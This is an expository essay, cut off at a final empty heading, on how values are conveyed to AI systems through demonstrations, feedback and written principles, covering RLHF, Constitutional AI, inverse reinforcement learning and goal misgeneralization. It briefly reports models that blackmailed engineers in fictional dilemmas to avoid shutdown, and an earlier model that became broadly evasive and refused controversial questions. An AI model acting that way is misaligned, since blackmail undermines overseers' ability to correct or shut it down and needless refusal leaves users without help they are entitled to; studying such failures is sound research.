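# Telling and Showing: Language Instruction and Behavioural Examples as Ways to Specify Values

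## The problem of passing values to a machine

Value specification is the task of conveying to an AI system what people want it to do and avoid. A person can describe what they want in words, give examples of good behaviour, or judge what the system does. These three ways of conveying values, called channels, differ in how much work they take and how much they leave the system to guess. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use all three.

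### The guide and the novice

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the problem with mushroom foraging. Some mushrooms are delicious and some are deadly, so a beginner who learns which are which by eating them may die. Suppose a guide who knows the deadly ones must prepare a beginner who will later forage alone. The guide can teach in four ways.

The guide can pick mushrooms while the novice watches. Each pick is a demonstration, an example of the wanted behaviour from which the learner must infer the goal or rule. If the guide walks past a red, spotted mushroom, the novice cannot tell whether the reason was its colour, its spots, its size or a full basket.

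The novice can also do the picking and let the guide judge the results. This is feedback, a judgement on the learner's own behaviour, such as a score, a correction or a choice between two outputs. It spares the guide the work of picking, but it covers only what the novice picks. If the novice never picks a certain deadly species, the guide never gets to reject it.

The other two ways use words. An instruction, such as "Take that one", specifies what to do in some situation. A description, such as "Spotted ones are poisonous", specifies what is good or bad and leaves the action to the learner. Sumers and colleagues treat an instruction as giving the learner part of a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and a description as giving part of a reward function.

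A reward function is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is. For the forager, it might give 2 to a tasty mushroom, 0 to a bland one and minus 1,000 to a deadly one. A learner with the right reward function can work out what to pick, provided it can also identify the mushrooms. The guide may be unable to write the numbers down, even after decades of picking safely. Much of the research on value specification deals with people in the guide's position, who recognise what they want when they see it but cannot state it in full.

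A lesson about mushrooms covers only a few kinds in one wood, and the novice will meet others. Generalization is how a learner applies a lesson to situations it did not include. It can go wrong even if the learner makes no mistakes during the lesson. A novice who has concluded "avoid red" and one who has concluded "avoid spots" will pick the same mushrooms as long as red and spots always occur together.

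### Inferring what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that a person usually programs the reward function by hand. This works for a game that keeps score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give two examples where it does not work, a robot that cleans a table and a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define a clean table in those terms. A programmer can write an approximation, but the robot will then often score well on it without doing what the programmer wanted.

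*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The method takes a record of what an expert did in various situations, assumes that the expert chose well, and looks for reward functions under which those choices would have been the best available. Many functions usually pass this test, so Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates the expert's behaviour from inferior alternatives. The learner can then train on that function as if a programmer had written it. In the wood, the novice would watch the guide fill a basket, work out which likes and fears would make exactly those picks the best ones, and use the answer in the next wood. A novice who only copied the guide's actions would not learn those likes and fears.

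Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learner would perform close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it inferred a different one. This guarantee is enough for someone who only wants the job done in familiar conditions, but it should be less reassuring to someone who wants the machine to have the right goal, because good performance in the conditions where the machine was trained is weak evidence of which goal it learned.

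Demonstration also requires somebody who can demonstrate. People cannot easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move, though they can often recognise good movement when they see it. Christiano and colleagues built on that ability, and the technique became the basis of what researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Three processes run side by side. The machine acts, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A person watches pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions of reward to fit the person's choices. The new predictions change the behaviour, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B, the formula that ties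 the numbers to the choices is

P(the person prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If clip A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

The method required people to judge less than 1% of the machine's interactions with its environment. The machine learned most of the Atari and simulated robotics tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of people's time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, a movement for which Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

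Before the contractors compared any clips, they read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The goal was therefore first stated in words, which the contractors turned into several hundred or several thousand choices because the 2017 system could not use the description itself.

### Words in the prompt and words in training

A language model can use the sentence, and developers can supply it in the prompt or through training. The prompt is the text the model receives while it works. It guides one task or conversation and does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training changes the parameters and so affects every later conversation, including those in which nobody raises the matter. Prompting is like a guide giving the novice a note at the edge of the wood, which is quick to write and easy to correct but helps only if the novice has it. Training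 is closer to a season of lessons, which are slower and harder to undo but stay with the novice on every walk.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict text. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained the model on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on the reward model, and called the result InstructGPT.

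Judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, so a good prompt closed less than half of the gap. Most of the judges had also supplied training data, which would tend to favour InstructGPT, but contractors who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. InstructGPT also generalized to instructions about computer code, and sometimes to instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training data.

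Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A further drawback is that nobody can read through tens of thousands of rankings and say what goal they add up to. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, cite this as one reason to put the goal into writing. Another reason came from their own earlier work at Anthropic, where contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the model had picked up a broader habit of evasion that its developers did not want. It often refused controversial questions altogether, and once it had received an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

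Their remedy was to replace human judgements of harm with about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. Training has two stages:

1. A model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it, often several times over with different principles. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.
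2. The trained model produces two answers to a request, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices train a reward model, together with human judgements of helpfulness, which Bai and colleagues kept. Reinforcement learning does the rest.

The principles therefore enter at both of the points where words can. They are used to prompt the model that criticises and compares responses, and they enter training through the examples and feedback derived from them. Much depends on how the prompted model applies the principles, and on the principles themselves, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. Developers can also train a model directly on texts about how it should behave, which is called document training.

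### What developers use in 2026

The ten principles have since grown into long public documents. Here, "written principles" means a document, such as a constitution or model specification, that states how an AI system should behave. Askell and Carlsmith wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, mainly for the model itself. They keep a short list of things Claude should never do, but otherwise prefer to explain what to weigh and why, because they think judgement handles unforeseen cases better than rules do. The document runs to 20,000 words. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Anthropic uses it both in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning.

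OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is written mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can read and debate it. It combines firm rules with defaults that users and developers can change. It also teaches by demonstration, using short worked examples that usually pair an answer that complies with one that does not. These examples address cases near a boundary that the rule alone might leave unclear.

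In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft had published its own rulebook in September.

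These documents supplement the older channels. OpenAI has no single method for teaching everything in its Spec, and says that following instructions, keeping to safety limits and having a certain personality often require different techniques. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. This is partly a problem of generalization, since a model can give the right answers in training for reasons nobody intended and then act differently when the situation changes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a case from the previous year in which researchers put models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

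### Three questions about the channels

Whether the guide uses examples or words, the novice may learn a different goal from the one the guide has in mind. Examples can fit several goals at once, as the red and spotted mushrooms do. Words also leave gaps. "Spotted ones are poisonous" doesn't cover the plain white ones, and it works only if the guide and the novice mean the same thing by "spotted".

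Teaching methods differ in how fast the learner comes to know what matters. A novice mushroom picker who needs two hundred corrections may end up as competent as one who needed a single sentence, but will have made many more mistakes on the way. Those mistakes hardly matter if the mushrooms are only bland, but if some are deadly, the order in which the novice learns things can matter more than the final result.

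The most dangerous species of mushroom may be so rare that none grows in the wood where the guide teaches, and nobody would want the novice to learn about it by trial. Sumers and colleagues note that a speaker can refer to things that are not present, including hazards the listener has never met, so the guide can at least describe the missing mushroom. It is harder to say whether the novice will recognise it from the description, and how far to rely on that.

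## What examples leave undetermined

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose mushrooms differ only in being red or brown, spotted or plain, and large or small. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. A complete rule for the forager classifies each kind as good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the guide shows the novice three kinds and makes clear whether each is good, the other five could still be either, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 rules. Each of those five kinds is good under sixteen of the remaining rules and bad under the other sixteen, so the novice learns nothing about them from the three examples alone.

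Feedback has the same limit. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of rules still possible. Getting from 256 rules to one takes eight halvings, so the novice would need a judgement on every kind. With ten features instead of three, there would be 1,024 kinds to judge, and the number of possible rules would have 309 digits.

People learn faster than this because they consider only some of the possible rules. A novice who assumes that only one feature matters has just six rules to consider, such as "red ones are bad" and "large ones are bad", and three well-chosen mushrooms are enough to settle on one. But the assumption can be fatal if it is wrong. Suppose the deadly mushrooms are those that are both red and spotted, and the guide shows three small, harmless ones: plain brown, plain red and spotted brown. The only one-feature rule that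 still fits is "large ones are bad", so the novice will eat a small red mushroom with spots, which is deadly.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Reward functions leave even more room, since they attach numbers to outcomes and not just verdicts. Ng and Russell proved in 2000 exactly which reward functions make a given way of behaving the best one available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. For every action a,

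(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each situation. P_π is a table of the chances of moving between situations if the person behaves as observed, and P_a is the same table if they take action a instead. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each situation onwards. The condition therefore means that the person could never gain by departing from the observed behaviour once and then returning to it.

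A reward function that gives zero to everything always meets this condition. However many walks the novice watches, she cannot rule out that the guide has no interest in mushrooms and would have been just as happy to fill the basket with stones. Other differences between reward functions are harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars.

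Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, changes a reward function more deeply without changing the best policy. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 5 in a clearing and 0 elsewhere, the forager gains about 5 points for walking into the clearing and loses 5 on the way out. These changes cancel over the whole walk, so the best route stays the same, even though anyone who read the new reward function would think the forager liked clearings.

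In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner could infer about a reward function from different kinds of data, given an unlimited amount of each.

| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Everything except which actions are best |
| Behaviour with errors that follow a known pattern | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
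| Comparisons of clips of any length, with errors that follow a known pattern | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, without errors | At least the units; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who makes none. If a perfect judge prefers clip A to clip B, we learn only that A is better. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, a fallible judge picks A more often the better it is than B, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often the judge errs. This works only if the errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour rarely does.

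Much of this ambiguity does no harm if the learner stays in the environment where it learned, which fits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that their learner would perform close to the expert. It matters more when conditions change. Suppose a path leads half the time to a meadow and half the time to a bog. A reward of 1 for each place gives the path an average value of 1, and so does a reward of 11 for the meadow and minus 9 for the bog. Watching people choose the path, however many times, can't show which pair of rewards is right. If floods then raise the chance of the bog to 90%, the path is still worth 1 under the first pair but minus 7 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's likely outcomes differ between the old and new environments, the data can leave its value in the new one completely undetermined.

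Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms therefore need another criterion to choose among the reward functions that fit the examples. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed and lists several criteria in use, including one that favours functions whose best policy closely matches the expert's average behaviour.

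### Telling values from errors

The results so far assume that the learner knows how well the person chooses, whether perfectly or with a known pattern of errors, but usually it does not. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what it would take to learn human values from behaviour, gives the example of someone who takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes they know about it will look for something they enjoy along the longer route. Similarly, a person who avoids risk out of habit, against their own interests, will seem to value the safer option more.

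Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle such cases, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations.

1. A reward function R represents what a person wants. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns R into a policy π. In symbols, p(R) = π.
2. Observation can reveal only π. To be generous, suppose the learner knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.
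3. Every reward function then fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.
4. The learner therefore needs a reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward function to another. An obvious candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. One describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another describes a person whose only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. A third describes a person who wants to do anything but that, and always fails. Given a program for π, each takes only a few more lines, and no pair can be much shorter than π because it has to generate π.
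6. Reversing both the wants and the planning in any pair gives another that fits and is about as simple. It describes a person who wants the exact opposite and consistently gets it wrong.
7. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to say how strong each bias is and when it operates.

A learner that chooses by simplicity would therefore pick an absurd pair over the reasonable one. Whatever it then did on the person's behalf, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

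Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand.

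The seventh step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. They support it by noting that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. None of this proves that no short program could recover a reasonable pair from behaviour. But the conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. If the reasonable pair were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would still not favour it, and the sixth step shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The reasonable pair could be the shortest in a contrived language, but someone would have to know which pair was reasonable to design that language.

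The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough. If we assume that people mostly get what they want when a choice is easy, we can rule out the possibility that someone always wants the opposite of what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They observe that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, and conclude that people share assumptions that did not come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will determine the rest. There is some support for this. Skalse and colleagues narrowed a reward function down a great deal by assuming one particular pattern of errors, and Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

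The reply is convincing as practical advice, but the main point still holds, because the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. If they are wrong, more data may only make the learner more confident in its mistake.

### An agent that learned to go right

A learner can pick up the wrong goal even if it receives the right reward every time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this is a general risk. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, an agent trained on one may pursue the other in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

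Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level.

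The part of the agent that chose its actions had even learned a different goal from the part that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

Later work has clarified what the agent failed to learn. An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a CoinRun agent hand over to an expert when it was unsure what to do. This improved its results,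 but asking for help at random moments worked better, and the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, long after it had passed the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. The controller given the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other, given only the agent's internal state, called the expert more often when there was no coin. This suggests the agent had no internal representation of the coin. If so, the agent had learned to detect only what helped it score, so it did not weigh two goals and choose the wrong one.

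A few well-chosen examples can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent do far better on randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

The share of such levels needed varies from task to task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied how many levels distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless these levels made up at least about 1% of the total in one game and about 10% in the other two. Their explanation is that training never finds the perfect policy, only one that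 is nearly as good. If the distinguishing levels are rare enough, an agent that gets all of them wrong is still nearly as good as one that gets them right.

Their remedy is to keep picking levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, because an agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that would correct it. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze, every version of the method worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The method did less well in a game with keys and chests, where one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score. The designers must also be able to generate the levels that would correct the agent and reward it correctly in them, which is hardest when those levels involve rare dangers.

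When examples fit more than one goal, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape, then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairings. Some agents trained in one stage and others in two, with different objects in each. Agents often kept goals from the first stage after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing.

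Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and could then predict which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. They could also predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history alone. The agents were small and the mazes simple, but the results show that developers may be able to predict how a particular learner will choose when its examples don't determine the choice.

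### Watching in many environments

Watching the same person in different surroundings can reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies along the way. Moving the walls so that the agent has to choose between x and y shows whether it likes y, and moving x further away shows how much. In their example, the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

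If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, very few experiments are needed. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs off the situations and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners meet in the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best situation is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For every other situation, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range in which the situation's value can lie.

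With 1,024 situations, the two tournaments take ten rounds each. Seven rounds of gambles then determine every value to within 1% of the distance between worst and best, for a total of 27 experiments. So few are needed because each experiment shows what the agent would do in every situation, which yields hundreds of choices at once.

No experimenter has that much control over the real world. Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They first tried learning from a single maze, using 100 different mazes and a range of settings. Even the best of these attempts misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. They also proved that, when experiments are costly, always choosing the maze that should rule out the most reward functions is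 close to the best possible strategy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea for human experts, whose time is expensive.

More environments help with the kind of ambiguity the CoinRun agent faced, but they don't help separate values from errors. Amin and Singh avoid that problem by assuming that the agent always chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

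### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes the expert is just doing the task. A teacher who knows someone is watching can choose more helpful examples. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better examples for teaching what "even" means.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this idea into a model and tested it on people. In the model, the teacher imagines an observer who sees a path j and works out how likely each reward function R is, on the assumption that the teacher is just doing the task. The teacher then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

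P(teacher shows j, given R) ∝ P(observer infers R, given j)^α

The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most informative paths.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the correct goal, and the other half according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Often two routes to a goal were equally short, but one of them looked for a while like a route to a different goal. People who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just trying to reach it.

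In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or make the player lose points, which gives eight possible reward functions, and the researchers told each participant which colours were safe. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it went out of their way to cross safe coloured tiles, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, which were always safe, and sometimes went back and forth between two of them. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others, and still earned about as many points.

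Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every path as an ordinary attempt at the task. The algorithm came closer to the true reward function when it learned from people who were showing. This is encouraging because it suggests that a machine can benefit from good teaching even if its algorithm doesn't account for teaching.

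However, the researchers had prevented the algorithm from assigning a positive value to any coloured tile. Without that restriction, it might have taken someone walking back and forth over purple tiles as evidence that they liked purple. The teachers also knew what the learner might get wrong, since only the three colours were in doubt. Someone who trains an agent to collect coins may never suspect that it could be learning to move to the right instead. And the participants could demonstrate the rule so well because they had already been told it, and they could have passed it on in a single sentence.

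## What words leave undetermined

### Four kinds of gap

Most of what people want is harder to state than which tiles were safe in Ho and colleagues' experiment, and words can fail to convey it in at least four ways.

A word may be vague enough to cover different behaviours. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) asked people to describe how they had arranged coloured blocks in a box. Some wrote that the blocks of one colour were "clustering" around a corner. A few of these people always put the blocks right against the walls, while others just put them somewhere near the corner.

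The speaker may leave something out. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", which leaves a robot to work out where they go.

The listener may follow the words but miss their purpose. If the guide tells the novice not to put spotted mushrooms in the basket, the novice can obey and still carry them home in a pocket.

Finally, a case may come up that nobody foresaw. Suppose the guide explains that the spotted ones are poisonous, and then heavy rain washes the spots off. The warning is clear and the novice knows its purpose, but neither the guide nor the novice had thought about rain.

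A speaker can define a vague word, supply a missing detail if the listener asks, and explain what a rule is for. Unforeseen cases are harder, because neither side knows there is anything to ask about.

### Rules for reading rules

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt that any list of rules, however long, would close all these gaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his central remark, that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". In 1982, Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about addition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. The argument runs roughly as follows.

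1. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Some such limit must exist, since you have only done finitely many sums.
2. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125.
3. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus". If both numbers are below 57, x quus y is the same as x + y. Otherwise it is 5. On this reading, the answer you should have given is 5.
4. Every sum you have ever done fits both rules, so your past answers cannot refute the sceptic.
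5. You reply that you learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But you have only counted so many heaps, and the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant something that gives 5 for the larger ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule you offer in the same way.

The sceptic grants that you remember everything you have done and thought, and still asks what makes it true that you meant plus, so the problem does not come from bad memory.

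Kripke argued that how you were disposed to answer doesn't settle what you meant. Our dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Our dispositions also include our mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this an error, but if people mean whatever they are disposed to answer, this person means some other operation and has answered correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has the same difficulty separating what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Kripke also rejected the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis.

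By this argument, "avoid the spotted ones" could mean avoiding spotted mushrooms in this wood and striped ones in the next. Nobody would take it that way, and Kripke himself called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild". The puzzle is what rules this reading out if neither the words nor the speaker's past use of them does.

### The reply from shared practice

Kripke answers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that other people rule it out. We can say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with ours often enough and their mistakes look like ordinary slips. If they answer 5, we correct them, and if they persist, we stop treating them as someone who can add. This practice is useful because it lets us rely on a grocer to count as we do when we buy five apples.

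Philosophers have challenged this answer. If there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, it is hard to see how a community could follow a rule about when to say that someone means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents several versions of this objection, which is a serious one for a theory of meaning. But for instructing a machine, it is enough to make the weaker claim that people with similar training who correct one another will apply most words the same way most of the time.

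A language model learns from an enormous record of this practice, including people correcting each other and arguing over what words mean, so it starts with the ordinary readings of "plus" and "spotted". The agent in CoinRun had no chance to learn these. This advantage makes quus-like misreadings of everyday words unlikely.

But having a record of a practice is not the same as taking part in it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that other people keep holding a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, arguing that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means being open to correction by others and having to justify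 oneself to them. By that standard, feedback brings a model at least partly into the practice, because people correct it.

Arithmetic is also an easy case because people agree on how to continue, but they often disagree about how to apply words like "harm" and "respect" to new situations. If people have not settled a question, a model cannot learn a settled answer from their writing.

A learner given a clear rule can reach the right answer without following it. Barman and colleagues gave ten open models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, one of the better ones, got 90 out of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of them. With 35 digits, its accuracy fell to 39%, although the rule was the same. These models are much weaker than the best of 2026, so we can infer little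 from their scores about what leading models can do. But someone who states a rule and then sees right answers is still left with a similar doubt about what the learner learned as someone who trained an agent on coins at the right-hand end of the level.

### What people leave out

Cuellar and colleagues measured how much people omit when they put a rule into words. They showed 35 participants eight pictures of red, green and blue blocks in and around a box. All the pictures obeyed the same twelve rules about where colours lay relative to one another and which things touched, but the researchers did not tell the participants the rules. The participants first made eight arrangements of their own that followed whatever patterns they had noticed. They then described the patterns in ordinary English, and finally in a formal language the researchers had taught them. An algorithm looked for rules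 that held in all eight of a person's arrangements and were unlikely to hold by chance.

| How people conveyed the rules | Rules 1–3 | Rules 4–6 | Rules 7–9 | Rules 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 88–91% | 74–88% |
| Ordinary English | 94% | 83% | 63% | 3% |
| Formal language | 80–86% | 20% | 6–9% | 0–3% |

On average, 92% of participants conveyed a given rule in their demonstrations, 61% in their English descriptions and 28% in their formal ones. At least 74% of participants followed each of the last three rules, but only about one in 35 put any given one of them into words. Participants agreed that an arrangement a computer had made from their demonstrations matched their patterns, but disagreed that one made from their formal rules did.

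The comparison favours demonstrations in some respects. The participants had learned from pictures, so they could reproduce a pattern without having noticed it. The algorithm also searched for rules in the same formal language the researchers had used to write the twelve rules, and a robot in a warehouse would not have that help. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an English sentence expresses a given rule is partly a matter of judgement. Even so, people can clearly act on a rule quite consistently without mentioning it when asked.

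Xu and Wu studied what people leave out of instructions. Fifty people watched videos of 15 household tasks and wrote down what they would tell another person to do, which produced 750 instructions. Each task consisted of one or more moves, each with an action, an object and a destination. For tasks with a single move, people used an average of 9.1 words and mentioned 95% of these details. For tasks with three or more moves, they used an average of 15.8 words and mentioned 74%.

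Much of what people did mention still required the listener to look around. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" covers every yellow object without naming any of them. The share of details that people named outright fell from 89% for single moves to 27% for the longest tasks. The number of moves they described separately also fell, from 100% of those needed to 21%.

To measure the effect of this, Xu and Wu gave differently worded instructions for 120 simulated tasks to three vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and written commands. The best model completed 38.0% of the tasks when the instruction stated everything, so it often failed for reasons other than missing information. Its success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points when it had to identify things from the scene, by 11.1 points when the instruction omitted them altogether, and by 15.2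 points when the instruction gave only an intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. Across the three models, each move that people would have grouped with others lowered the success rate by 4.4 to 5.2 points, about as much as a missing object or destination did.

People had written these instructions for other people, who would have had little trouble with them. A person who hears "clear the table so I can work here" can tell that the cups have to go and the laptop can stay. Longer instructions would help the robots, but so would a better understanding of how human listeners infer what an instruction leaves out.

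### The pragmatic listener

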